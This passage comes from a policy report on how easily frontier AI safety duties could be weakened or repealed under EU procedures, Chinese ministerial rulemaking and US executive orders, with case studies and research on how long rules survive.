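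The EU can move even faster. On February 26, 2025, the Commission proposed postponing rules that require large companies to report on sustainability and check their supply chains. Parliament used its urgent procedure, and the postponement entered into force on April 17, 50 days after the proposal. Parliament has been using that procedure more often, which helps explain why 118 of the 415 laws it completed between 2019 and 2024 needed no trilogue, up from 28 of 401 in the previous term.

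### What the Omnibus changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the final form of the Omnibus, replaced the Commission's flexible start with fixed dates. Besides the sixteen-month delay for stand-alone high-risk systems, it moved the duties for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. It gave member states an extra year to set up sandboxes, which are supervised programs for testing new AI systems. Companies whose generative AI was on the market before August 2026 got four more months to start marking its output as artificial.

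The AI literacy duty weakened less than Cooley's account suggests, because companies must still "take measures to support" their employees' understanding of AI.

Parliament and the Council also made the act stricter in places. From December 2, 2026, it bans AI systems that make realistic nude or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider that didn't intend its system for this can still break the ban if such output is foreseeable and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The AI Office gained sole authority over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, including powers to inspect premises and impose fines.

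The Omnibus makes 43 numbered changes to the AI Act, but none of them alters Article 53, Article 55 or the computing threshold in Article 51. (The Omnibus does amend an Article 53, but in the EU's aviation safety law.) Providers of the most capable models therefore still have the same safety duties.

### Did the procedure protect the frontier duties?

The Commission's control over proposals may explain why the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025. A month earlier, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year delay to both these duties and the rules on high-risk systems. In the US, one sympathetic member of Congress could have introduced a bill to delay them, but in the EU only the Commission could propose the change, and its spokesman said there would be no pause.

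Four months later, the Commission proposed a delay for high-risk systems after all, and large majorities in Parliament supported it. The procedure did not prevent this delay, even though the high-risk duties were in the same regulation as the frontier duties and had the same formal protection.

Parliament and the Council could also have added changes that the Commission had not asked for. They did this with the ban on nude images, which followed a scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok. In PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, called the ban a key part of Parliament's mandate. They also changed the machinery regulation, which the Commission had not proposed to amend. Anyone in either institution who wanted to weaken Article 55 therefore had a suitable bill for seven months. The Commission might have withdrawn the bill in response to such an amendment,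 but the dispute that held the bill up was about products.

It therefore seems more likely that nobody with enough power seriously tried to remove the frontier duties. They were already in force when the Commission made its proposal, so lawmakers could not postpone their start. The argument about missing standards did not apply either, because developers had been able to follow a code of practice since July 2025. The duties also covered only a few companies, most of them American, while the high-risk rules would reach banks, hospitals and manufacturers across Europe.

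A stronger attempt might have found a majority in Parliament. The European People's Party, the main center-right group, and the three groups to its right had 377 members between them, enough for a majority, and had already voted together in November 2025 to cut back sustainability rules. Most members of those three groups abstained on the Omnibus, according to HowTheyVote.eu, which does not show whether they wanted deeper cuts. The People's Party would not need the center-left's votes to end frontier safety duties, though it might not want to end them.

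The Council is harder to predict, and it may protect better against repeal, since 13 governments could block one. But if a future Commission proposed suspending Article 55 and both Parliament and the Council were willing, the suspension could become law within eight months, or perhaps two under the urgent procedure. For now, the debate in Brussels is more about enforcing the duties than repealing them. In late November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

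### Who could challenge a repeal in court

Any member state, Parliament, the Council or the Commission can ask the Court of Justice to annul a new EU law within two months of its publication, without having to show that the law has harmed them. If the EU repealed Article 55, a single outvoted government could sue. In the United States, it would have been hard to find anyone with the right to sue over the loss of the Commerce Department's reporting rule. Private citizens and campaign groups would find it harder to sue in the EU too, because they normally have to show that a law affects them individually.

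A government that challenged a repeal of Article 55 would find it difficult to win, because the Court usually gives legislators wide discretion on policy. The Court does expect them to have considered the evidence, though. In October 2024 it annulled an EU rule that required trucks to return to their home base every eight weeks, because Parliament and the Council had not shown that they had enough information to judge whether the rule was proportionate. The government could try the same argument if lawmakers had rushed the repeal through without studying its effects on safety.

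### Changing which models are covered

The Commission can change some parts of the AI Act without the ordinary legislative procedure by adopting delegated acts, which Parliament and the Council have authorized it to do on limited subjects. Article 97 lists the provisions that allow this. One of them, Article 51(3), lets the Commission move the threshold that determines which models are presumed to carry the safety duties in Article 55. The Commission cannot delete any of those duties through a delegated act, because Article 55 is not on the list.

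The Commission is supposed to use this power to keep the threshold in line with technical progress. It could lower the threshold to include smaller but more efficient models, or raise it and release some developers from Article 55. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. The act takes effect unless one of them objects.

Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object to a delegated act. The Council of the European Union requires a larger majority than usual when it votes on something other than a Commission proposal, so at least 20 of the 27 governments, with at least 65% of the EU's population, would have to support an objection. This puts the burden of gathering votes on opponents of a change instead of its supporters. If the Commission proposed amending the regulation to raise the threshold, 13 governments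 could block it. If it used a delegated act, those 13 would need at least seven more to stop it.

Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power to adopt delegated acts at any time, by the same majorities, but delegated acts already in force would stay in force. The power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless either institution objects.

These checks did not stop the Commission from loosening a limit on car emissions in 2016, when it let new diesel cars emit up to 2.1 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides in road tests. It used an older procedure that, like the present one, let Parliament object, but only 317 members voted to do so and 376 were needed. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, and in 2018 a lower EU court ruled that the Commission had no power to loosen the limit. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in 2022 because the cities had no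 right to bring the case.

A member state would not have had that problem, and it would have a good argument if the Commission raised the AI threshold too far. The treaties allow delegated acts to change only "non-essential" parts of a law. If the Commission set the threshold so high that no model reached it, Article 55 would apply to almost nothing, and a court would probably regard that as an essential change.

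The Commission can also exempt a single model. Under Article 52, a developer whose model passes the threshold may argue that it exceptionally does not pose systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the duties in Article 55 do not apply to the model, and neither Parliament nor the Council has a period in which to object. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

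### Changing what developers must do to comply

Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how. Much of the missing detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with the AI Office's help and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

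The eighth commitment in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a developer to decide who inside the company oversees systemic risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides independent assurance. The developer must also give those people enough money, staff, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a detailed checklist for applying the commitment. By publishing such advice, the Commission can influence what developers do without changing the code.

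The AI Office can invite developers and experts to revise the code. The Commission then assesses whether the new version covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and must publish its assessment. It must take "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, where the member states sit, but neither the board nor Parliament can veto a weaker code. If the new code is stricter, a company that dislikes it can decline to sign and show another way that it meets those duties.

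In the Omnibus, Parliament and the Council removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU by approving it through an implementing act, a binding measure that a committee of member states helps to control. They did so on the ground that codes have "limited legal effect". The Commission can therefore no longer extend the code in this way to Meta and other companies that have not signed it. But if the AI Office finds a code inadequate, the Commission can still use an implementing act to write common rules for carrying out Articles 53 and 55.

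Article 55 would still apply if the code were weakened, and a developer could still break the law by ignoring a serious risk. But developers can rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate, so a lenient one would make compliance easier for everyone who signed it. The Commission also decides when to act against violations. Since August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

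The Commission's guidelines are easier still to change. The guidelines it issued in July 2025 explain which companies count as providers of general-purpose models. For example, a company that modifies another developer's model generally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the Commission raised that share to a half, some companies that modify frontier models would no longer expect to have to meet the duties in Article 55.

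The Commission can replace its AI Act guidelines by itself. Member states can give their views through the AI Board, but neither they nor Parliament can block new guidelines. Guidelines do not bind the courts, so a judge could decide that the Act covers a company the Commission had treated as exempt. The Court of Justice has also held that the Commission must treat companies equally, and so may not depart from its own guidelines in a particular case without a good reason. This gives developers some protection against suddenly stricter treatment, but the Commission can still adopt more lenient guidelines for everybody.

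## How freely can Chinese ministries revise their own measures?

A Chinese ministry can amend or repeal its own departmental rule without a vote in the national legislature, and no court can annul the change. It must publish a draft, approve the change at an internal meeting and get its minister's signature. In four recent cases this took four to seven months, but the law lets a ministry finish much sooner if it needs to. A ministry has less freedom to change AI rules it issued jointly with others, and all ministries take orders from the State Council and the Communist Party.

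### What a ministry may put in a rule

Article 91 of the Legislation Law, the national law on how China makes laws, lets ministries and some other agencies issue rules within their areas of authority. A rule may not take away people's rights or add to their obligations unless it has a basis in a national law or a State Council regulation, decision or order.

This makes it legally easier to loosen a rule than to tighten one. If the Cyberspace Administration wanted developers to test their models for signs of escaping human control, it would need a higher text that supported the new duty. It could later delete the duty without such a text, unless a higher law required the duty. But the State Council can supply the missing basis with an ordinary decision, so a ministry with the premier's support should have little trouble adding a duty.

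Since 2023, Article 91 has also covered bodies that a national law authorizes to make rules. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) gives the example of the State Cryptography Administration, "a Communist Party entity with only a nominal state identity". The Cyberspace Administration is in a similar position because it is the same organization as the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Party body that Xi Jinping chairs.

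### The steps for changing a rule

Ministries must follow the State Council's *Regulations on Procedures for the Formulation of Rules (Revised in 2017)* (2017). The State Council revised the parallel procedure for its own regulations in May 2026, but it has apparently not changed the one for ministries since 2017. Under Article 39 of these rulemaking regulations, a ministry that amends or repeals a rule follows the same steps as one that writes a new rule:

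1. The ministry puts the change on its yearly rulemaking plan. It can add a project during the year if it gives an extra justification.
2. The drafters consult any other ministry whose work the change affects. They publish the draft with an explanation and take comments, generally for at least 30 days (Article 15).
3. The ministry's legal office reviews the draft. It can send the draft back if the drafters skipped the public comments or have not properly consulted a ministry that objects.
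4. A meeting of the ministry's leadership decides on the text, and the minister signs an order publishing it (Articles 95 and 96 of the Legislation Law).
5. The change takes effect at least 30 days after publication (Article 32).
6. The ministry files the text with the State Council within 30 days of publication.

The comment period and the wait before the change takes effect together take about two months, but a ministry can shorten both. Article 15 requires a 30-day comment period only "generally", and a ministry can skip publishing the draft if the law requires secrecy. Article 32 allows a rule to take effect on the day of publication if it concerns national security, exchange rates or monetary policy, or if waiting would hinder its implementation. A ministry could probably finish a repeal it considered urgent within a few weeks.

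A ministry can also change what a rule means without amending it. Article 33 lets the issuer of a rule publish an interpretation, which has the same force as the rule itself. The legal office reviews the interpretation roughly as it would review a draft rule, but Article 33 does not mention public comments or a 30-day wait. For example, the generative AI measures cover services offered to the public, so a narrow interpretation of "public" could release some companies from them. The Commission's guidelines on the EU's AI Act can have a similar effect, but judges may disregard the guidelines. Interpretations under Article 33 are meant to clarify a rule or apply it to new circumstances, so one that contradicted the text would be open to objection.

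Article 37 requires ministries to review their rules from time to time and to amend or repeal any that no longer suit "comprehensively deepening reform" or economic and social development. These phrases are broad enough to justify almost any change in policy. An American agency repealing a regulation has to give reasons that could survive in court, while a Chinese ministry could comply with Article 37 by citing a new economic priority.

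### Who can overrule a ministry

Under Article 108 of the Legislation Law, the State Council can alter or annul a departmental rule if it considers the rule inappropriate, or if the ministry exceeded its powers, broke the required procedure or contradicted a higher law. Ministries must file every rule with the State Council, and its *Regulations on the Record-filing Review of Regulations and Rules* (2024) require its review office to examine each one. When several ministries issue a rule together, the lead ministry files it.

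Courts have much less power over rules. China's Administrative Litigation Law does not let anyone sue to annul a departmental rule. Someone challenging a specific official decision can ask the court to review some of the lower-ranking documents it was based on, but not departmental rules. So neither developers nor safety groups can ask a judge to strike down a safety duty in a rule or restore one that a ministry has repealed.

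Any citizen, company or organization can write to the State Council and argue that a ministry's rule conflicts with a national law or a State Council regulation. This would help someone who thought a ministry had exceeded its authority, but it would do little for someone who wanted a repealed duty restored, because removing a duty usually doesn't contradict any higher law. No national law currently requires frontier AI developers to guard against loss of control, for example, so a ministry that repealed such a duty would not be contradicting one.

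### Would all seven issuers have to agree to change the generative AI measures?

When a subject falls under the authority of two or more ministries, Article 92 of the Legislation Law lets them either ask the State Council for a regulation or issue a rule jointly. Under Article 9 of the rulemaking regulations, a rule that one ministry issues alone on such a subject is void. The heads of all the ministries involved must sign a joint rule.

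Joint rules are common in internet regulation. For example, a list of new laws from the law firm Han Kun includes a May 2026 rule on distributing online content through several channels. The Cyberspace Administration issued it with the ministries for police and culture and the regulators for markets and broadcasting. The group of issuing agencies differs from rule to rule, so a ministry that has a say over one AI rule may have none over the next.

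The Cyberspace Administration led the seven bodies that issued the generative AI measures in 2023. The others were the planning agency (the National Development and Reform Commission), the broadcasting regulator and the ministries of education, science, industry and public security. The rulemaking regulations imply that the Cyberspace Administration could not repeal the measures by itself, though they do not expressly require the same seven bodies to approve a change. Article 39 applies the rulemaking procedure to amendments and repeals, and Article 9 makes joint action part of that procedure for subjects that fall under more than one department.

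The revision of an earlier joint rule supports this reading. In 2020, twelve agencies issued the Cybersecurity Review Measures, which let the government examine technology purchases that might threaten national security. In early July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, the Cyberspace Administration opened a security review of the company. On July 10 it published a draft revision that would require internet platforms holding data on more than a million users to pass a review before listing abroad. Although the Cyberspace Administration, the lead agency, was plainly in a hurry, it still got every other agency's consent, and all twelve original issuers joined the securities regulator in issuing the final version.

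One example does not prove that the law requires this. If the Cyberspace Administration wanted to change only a clause about its own filing system, it could argue that the clause was not a shared subject, or it could issue a separate rule that contradicted the joint one. Under Article 103 of the Legislation Law, a newer rule prevails over an older one from the same issuer, but the Cyberspace Administration alone is arguably a different issuer from the seven bodies together. Departmental rules have equal rank, so if the two conflicted, the State Council would decide which applied.

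Joint action is also less work than it sounds. According to the order publishing the generative AI measures, the Cyberspace Administration adopted them at one of its own meetings and the other six bodies agreed. The order shows no sign of seven separate rounds of drafting and public comment. Presumably one body could also prepare a repeal and obtain the consent of the other six.

The need for that consent may still protect a safety duty slightly. For example, the police ministry might object if the planning agency proposed dropping security checks that slowed investment. But the planning agency could also use the requirement to hold up a stricter rule. If the ministries could not agree, the State Council could settle the matter without the consent of any of the seven issuers. It can alter or annul the measures under Article 108, or replace them with a regulation of its own.

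### The Party's role above the ministries

The State Council's 2017 revision of the rulemaking regulations added a requirement that rules carry out the Party's policies and decisions. It also told ministries to report major economic and social rules to the Party committee or Party group at their own level, which in a ministry is usually a small group of its most senior officials. A rule that supplements a law on political matters may have to go to the Party's Central Committee.

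These provisions require reporting but do not formally give the Party a vote. In practice, the Party decides who becomes a minister, and the Cyberspace Administration is itself part of the Party's organization. It is hard to imagine seven ministries keeping or repealing an AI rule against the top leadership's wishes.

A Party priority can change the law quickly. On November 5, 2026, the State Council amended 14 of its own regulations and repealed four, with immediate effect. The first reason it gave was the Party leadership's campaign against pointless paperwork for local officials. Many of the amendments removed requirements to write plans from regulations on subjects such as archives, rivers, drought, earthquake monitoring and rehabilitation for disabled people. Xinhua reported that Premier Li Qiang signed the order making these changes.

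One of the texts the State Council repealed was its regulation on the safe management of hazardous chemicals, which had been in force in various versions since 2002. The national legislature had passed a law on hazardous chemical safety in December 2025, so a higher-ranking text already covered the subject. Counting repeals would therefore overstate how often the Chinese government gives up a safety duty.

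Chinese authorities routinely amend and repeal regulations in batches. In August 2026 the State Council amended 12 regulations and repealed three to fit a new environmental code, and the changes took effect two days after Xinhua reported them. Vice Minister of Justice Wu Zeng said at a press conference covered by the news site Huanqiu that seven batches amended 58 laws and regulations and repealed 28 between 2021 and 2025. These figures exclude departmental rules, but Article 37 requires ministries to carry out the same kind of review. A ministry could drop an AI duty as one item in a long list of changes, much as Trump revoked Biden's AI order as one of dozens of items.

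### How long recent changes took

| Rule | Draft published | Final text | In force | Days from draft to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Review Measures (revision) | July 10, 2021 | January 4, 2022 | February 15, 2022 | 220 |
| Generative AI measures | April 11, 2023 | July 13, 2023 | August 15, 2023 | 126 |
| Data-export provisions | September 28, 2023 | March 22, 2024 | March 22, 2024 | 176 |
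| AI companion measures | December 27, 2025 | April 10, 2026 | July 15, 2026 | 200 |

All four were faster than the EU's 250-day amendment of the AI Act. The AI companion measures, which formally concern "human-like" interactive services, took 104 days from draft to adoption, and companies then had 96 days to prepare. A repeal would not need that preparation period, because companies can stop complying without months of notice.

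The Cyberspace Administration published the first draft of the generative AI measures alone in April 2023, and it was stricter than the final version. It required AI-generated content to be true and accurate, and developers to guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. Developers would have had three months to retrain a model that produced forbidden content so that it would not do so again. Violations for which no other law set a penalty could have brought fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

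Companies and legal scholars objected that no developer of a language model could guarantee accurate output. By July most of the strictest wording was gone. The final version required developers to take "effective measures" to improve the accuracy of their models' output and the quality of their training data. It dropped the three-month deadline and the fines, and expressly excluded research and internal use. It also limited the security assessment, which the draft had required before any generative AI product served the public, to services able to influence public opinion or mobilize people.

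The regulator adopted the final text only 13 days after comments closed on May 10, which is little time for so many changes, so it had probably begun negotiating with the other ministries much earlier. Some of them, such as the planning agency and the science ministry, are responsible for promoting technology, and their involvement may explain part of the softening. But the draft was not binding, so softening it did not remove any existing duty from developers.

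**Loosening a rule in force.** The data-export case is a better guide to how China might reverse a frontier safety duty, because companies already had to comply with the older rules. From September 2022, a company holding personal data on more than a million people needed a government security assessment before sending any of that data abroad. Smaller companies also needed one if they had exported data on 100,000 people, or sensitive data on 10,000, since the start of the previous year. Foreign businesses complained that the assessments were slow and could be required for ordinary activities such as sending staff records to headquarters.

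In August 2023, with foreign investment falling, the State Council published a plan to attract more of it, which called for easier data transfers. Less than seven weeks later, the Cyberspace Administration published a draft rule and allowed 17 days for comments instead of the usual 30. Article 2 of the rulemaking regulations voids rules made in breach of the procedure, but nobody appears to have challenged this rule on that ground. The shorter period was presumably permitted because Article 15 requires 30 days only "generally".

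The final provisions came out on March 22, 2024 and took effect the same day, ending a strict system that had lasted less than 19 months. Companies that export non-sensitive data on fewer than 100,000 people in a year no longer need an assessment, a standard contract or a certificate. The regulator had set that limit at 10,000 in the draft and raised it after the comments. It also exempted many transfers needed for contracts and staff management.

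The Cyberspace Administration kept its 2022 measures in force without amending them, but added an article to the new provisions saying that the new provisions prevail wherever the two conflict. A reader who finds only the older text will therefore get the wrong thresholds. The regulator could act alone because it had issued the older measures alone. It did not need to ask the legislature because the national Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 had left it to decide how much data a company could export before needing an assessment.

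This reversal happened because the leadership had become more worried about investment than about data leaving the country, not because of an election or a change of leader. The rules followed within about seven months. A frontier safety duty in a departmental rule could weaken in the same way if Chinese developers fell behind and Beijing blamed regulation.

After a repeal, the other rules in force would determine which duties survived. If the seven issuers repealed the generative AI measures, providers would still have some duties under 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, including security assessments and registration for services that can sway public opinion. These duties mostly concern content, so they would be a poor substitute for a duty to prevent loss of control.

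### Why a national law is harder to change

A ministry cannot amend or repeal a national law. Under Article 63 of the Legislation Law, the legislature must amend or repeal a law by the same procedure it uses to pass one. This normally involves three reviews over six to fourteen months, then approval by a majority of all members of its Standing Committee. After a review, the committee generally publishes the draft for at least 30 days of comment.

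The Standing Committee rarely votes down a bill, but it can decline to vote. In April 2015 the State Council proposed amending the law on "special equipment", such as boilers, elevators and cable cars, to abolish the license that companies need to inspect and test this equipment. Many lawmakers worried about safety, according to NPC Observer, and the proposal expired in April 2017 without a vote. If the license had existed only in a departmental rule, the ministry responsible could have abolished it without the committee's approval.

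The episode is encouraging for anyone who wants a safety duty to last. But boilers and elevators were not very important politically, so it doesn't show that the Standing Committee would resist the top leadership over AI, which the Chinese government treats as a strategic industry.

Since 2023, the Standing Committee has also had a faster procedure for emergencies, which lets it pass even broad or disputed bills after a single review. It decides for itself what counts as an emergency. NPC Observer warned that using the procedure would mean no public participation and less scrutiny.

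Article 16 of the Legislation Law provides a less conspicuous way to reverse a duty. It lets the legislature authorize a temporary suspension of parts of a law on particular matters when reform and development require it. NPC Observer explains that decisions of this general kind are exempt from the three-review process. Until 2023, the legislature could suspend provisions only in certain regions. It could now suspend a safety duty nationwide for a few years without changing the law's text.

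The Standing Committee did something similar with the Securities Law. In 2015 it was considering a bill to make it easier for companies to sell shares to the public, but the bill stalled when the stock market crashed. That December the committee separately authorized a trial of the new system, long before lawmakers settled their disagreements over the bill.

Ministries cannot contradict a State Council regulation either, but the State Council can change one without the legislature. According to NPC Observer's *Unpacking Proposed Changes to the State Council’s Regulation-Making Procedures* (2025), such a regulation normally goes through four stages: the State Council adds it to its agenda, an agency drafts it, the Ministry of Justice reviews the draft, and the State Council's leaders approve it for the premier to sign.

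Since July 1, 2026, China has had a faster track for urgent administrative regulations that are narrow and involve no major dispute, according to Xinhua's *China modifies procedures for formulation of administrative regulations* (2026). If an AI safety duty were moved into an administrative regulation, the ministries could not change it, but a premier carrying out a new Party policy still could.

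### How close China is to an AI law

The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law for submission to the legislature. In its 2025 plan, the State Council dropped the draft and promised only to advance legislation on the "healthy development" of AI. Many observers concluded that Beijing preferred to keep regulating through narrower rules while the technology changed.

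Officials became more definite about an AI law in 2026. In March the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster research on AI legislation. On July 31 Jiang Yi, the planning agency's spokesman, said the agency would speed up the legislative process for an AI law, the Securities Times reported. Jiang presented this as part of balancing development and security. The law would help create an AI governance approach with Chinese characteristics, according to *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*, a report in the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報. Jiang also called for closer monitoring of risks and for humans to stay in charge of AI's development.

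On November 3 Wang Ruomeng, another official of the agency, described two lines of work, Caixin reported. One is "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, which would draw on China's experience with its existing rules. The other is a set of laws and rules on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, with safety standards for a system's whole life cycle. Caixin had also covered a model AI law that scholars at Zhejiang University proposed in October.

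None of these officials gave a date, and the planning agency does not decide when the legislature takes up a bill. Beijing has also promised an AI law before and then dropped it from its plans. Even if the Standing Committee held a first review in February 2027, a bill taking the usual six to fourteen months would pass between August 2027 and April 2028. The bill could pass sooner if the leadership wanted it to.

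Even if China passed an AI law, its ministries might still control AI policy. National laws in China often state a duty in general terms and leave agencies to write the details, normally within a year under Article 66 of the Legislation Law. An AI law might require developers of powerful models to prevent loss of control, while letting the Cyberspace Administration decide which models count as powerful. The regulator could then raise that threshold after 17 days of public comment and with immediate effect, as it did for data exports.

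## What does research show about which rules last?

Political scientists have studied how long rules last mostly in the United States, where the government publishes tables of what became of each executive order. Although a president can revoke any order in a day, presidents have left in place about three quarters of the orders issued since 1937. They are more likely to revoke orders when the White House changes party, but the effect is smaller than the revocation of Biden's AI order might suggest.

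### Why counting veto players can mislead

Much of this research starts from the theory of veto players, the people or bodies who must agree to a change. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) compares Greece, where only the parliament must agree to a new law, with the United States, where the House, the Senate and the president must normally all agree. Tsebelis argues in his later book, *Veto Players*, that policy becomes harder to change when there are more of these players and when their views are further apart.

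A scale of policy positions illustrates both effects. Suppose 0 means no safety duties for frontier developers, 10 means no company may release a model without a government license, and the present law is at 6. Each player accepts a new law only if it is closer to that player's preferred position than the present law is. A player who prefers 4 would accept anything between 2 and 6, because 2 and 6 are equally far from 4.

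| Points the veto players prefer | New laws that all of them would accept |
|---|---|
| 2 | Anything from 0 up to 6 |
| 2 and 4 | Between 2 and 6 |
| 2 and 8 | None |
| 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 | None |
| 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4 | Between 2 and 6 |

The seven players in the last row can weaken the law as far as the pair at 2 and 4 can. The pair at 2 and 8 cannot change it at all, and adding three more players between them makes no difference. A veto player positioned between the others has no effect on what can change, which Tsebelis calls absorption.

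Distance between the players protects a law only if the law lies between them. If the law were at 10 and the players at 2 and 8, both would accept anything between 6 and 10. Something like this happened with the EU's Digital Omnibus, when the Commission, Parliament and the Council all wanted later dates for the high-risk duties than the AI Act had set.

Absorption explains why the seven bodies behind China's generative AI measures, or California's governor and two Democratic chambers, may act almost as a single player. From January 2027, the US House, Senate and president will be further apart on policy, so a federal statute passed before then would be harder to repeal.

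The number of players who can block a measure can also depend on the route a government chooses. When François Mitterrand was president of France and his opponents controlled parliament, he refused to sign measures that the government wanted to issue by ordinance, a kind of decree. The government then passed the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. Similarly, it takes more governments to block an increase in the AI Act's computing threshold if the European Commission makes it by delegated act than if it is proposed in a new regulation.

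### How often presidents revoke executive orders

An executive order has one veto player, so the theory implies that orders should be the least stable of the four forms. *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower, 2017) tested what makes some orders last longer than others, using data on revocations between 1937 and 2013. Thrower used survival analysis to estimate the risk that a president will revoke an order in each year it is in force, given the order's features and the politics of that year.

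Thrower found that the risk of an order being reversed rises with the ideological distance between the president who signed it and the current one. Orders that rest on a recent statute or concern foreign policy last longer. Orders issued during conflict with Congress also last longer, which Thrower's *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* attributes to higher quality and broader agreement. A president who expects resistance presumably writes a more cautious order, which gives a successor less reason to remove it.

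In *Executive Action that Lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky rechecked her data before extending it. They found 20 missing revocations and 65 orders for which the data named the wrong revoking president. Correcting these errors changed the results little. But depending on which control variables they included, divided government appeared to lengthen an order's life, shorten it or have no clear effect. The finding that held up best was that presidents revoke the orders of predecessors they disagree with.

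In 1986, Ronald Reagan signed an order revoking more than 360 earlier ones, about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's data. Reagan was promoting deregulation at the time, and newspapers reported the record number, but the White House described the revoked orders as "obsolete or inactive" and hardly any policy changed. The main effects Thrower found are weaker when that order is excluded.

To avoid these problems, Lowande and Poznansky used a simpler measure, which was whether a president revoked each order during the next full presidential term. Their data covers nearly 6,500 orders issued between 1937 and January 18, 2021. The main analysis leaves out ceremonial orders, such as those creating medals or closing offices for a holiday. Presidents never revoked 74% of the remaining orders.

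The average chance of revocation in the next term was 11%. It was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the president who signed the order had a friendly Congress. So more than four in five orders survived the next term even under an opposing president.

### Orders whose results a successor cannot undo

Lowande and Poznansky were mainly interested in what an order does to the world before a successor can reach it. A new president can revoke an order to sell federal land, but the land still belongs to the buyer. They classified an order's outcome as "immutable" if the order did at least one of three things:

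- released something the government could not get back, such as land or classified information
- physically moved or altered property
- assigned property or staff to a particular purpose

About 41% of orders met the test. The researchers classified 63% of the orders automatically, from phrases in their titles, and read the rest without knowing the date or the president. In a trial on 200 orders, two people working separately agreed on 88.5%.

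Presidents later revoked 21% of the orders with immutable outcomes and 30% of the others. The gap shrank to 6.6 percentage points when the researchers looked only at the next term and allowed for political conditions. Among the 3,512 orders rated on an existing scale of importance, those with immutable outcomes tended to rank higher, so triviality probably doesn't explain why they lasted longer.

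The "immutable" category includes some orders whose effects can change, though. One is a 1940 order that set aside land in Nevada for target practice, which the government later gave another use. The list of title phrases also puts orders "imposing sanctions" in this category, and a president can lift sanctions. The comparison is therefore partly between orders that use the government's property, staff or coercive power directly and orders that set policy for others to carry out.

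The researchers also expected a change of party to matter less for immutable orders, since a successor would gain less by revoking them. The estimates point that way, but the difference between immutable and other orders is too uncertain to confirm this. New presidents may enjoy revoking an opponent's order even when doing so achieves nothing.

Their three case studies show how results can outlast a formal reversal, or prevent one:

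**Police equipment.** In 2015 Barack Obama ordered local police to return some military equipment, including tracked armored vehicles and grenade launchers. They did so within six months, and the Defense Department scrapped much of it. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but the police did not get the equipment back, and the amount in circulation did not generally rise.

**Guantanamo.** On his second day in office, Obama ordered the military prison at Guantanamo Bay closed within a year, but he never managed to close it. George W. Bush's officials had obtained some evidence by coercion and had collected little that would stand up in court, so the detainees were difficult to prosecute. Other countries were reluctant to take them.

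Trump moved the US embassy from Tel Aviv to Jerusalem in 2018, and the government sold the ambassador's old residence. Joe Biden said during his 2020 campaign that he would not have made the move but would not reverse it.

Frontier safety duties mostly belong in the group that is easier to revoke. A requirement to test next year's model or report next year's incidents works only as long as someone enforces it, and it does not commit any government property. Disclosure is a partial exception, because a later government can cancel the duty to publish test results but cannot make secret again the results that a developer has already published.

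Until the early 1950s, most executive orders had physical results that could not be reversed. Since the Reagan administration, only about one in five have. Lowande and Poznansky think presidents have used up many of the opportunities for such orders, because there is only so much public land to give away. Recent orders are therefore more likely than old ones to be the kind that presidents revoke more often.

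### Why presidents leave most orders alone

Many old orders have already served their purpose, and revoking them would bring a president little beyond publicity. Others still matter, but revoking them takes effort. Thrower, drawing on the political scientist Andrew Rudalevige's archival research, describes executive orders as the product of negotiations that can involve several agencies. A president who wants to replace an old policy, and not just end it, may have to negotiate again.

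The effort of revoking orders limits how many a new administration revokes at once. According to *Between Two Fires*, a working paper on how presidents change one another's orders, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked 9 of Bush's in 2009, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's on taking office in 2017. In January 2025, Trump revoked 78 orders and memoranda. A team that prepares a list before inauguration day can add another order with little extra work, so the effort required may protect orders less than it used to.

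Presidents can amend an order instead of revoking it. The working paper tracks 2,951 non-ceremonial orders issued between 1955 and 2013. Presidents revoked 972 of them (32.9%) and made substantive amendments to 330 (11.2%). The revocation rate is higher than in Lowande and Poznansky's study partly because the working paper counts an order as revoked if a later one completely replaced it, even if the government's tables use another word. Fewer than 1% of the amendments made between 1949 and 2013 essentially rewrote an order.

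In the working paper's data, the average chance that a president would revoke an order in a given year was 1.1%. At that rate, presidents would revoke about 4% of orders in a four-year term, well below the 11% that Lowande and Poznansky found for the term after an order's issue. The two datasets cover different periods, but the comparison suggests that orders are most likely to be revoked while they are fairly new.

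The working paper also found that political opposition deters revocation. The odds of a president revoking an order were 86% lower when the other party controlled Congress than under unified government. They fell by 83% when public disapproval of the president rose from 28% to 46%. Congress can punish a president through hearings, budgets and delayed appointments even if it cannot pass a law restoring the revoked order.

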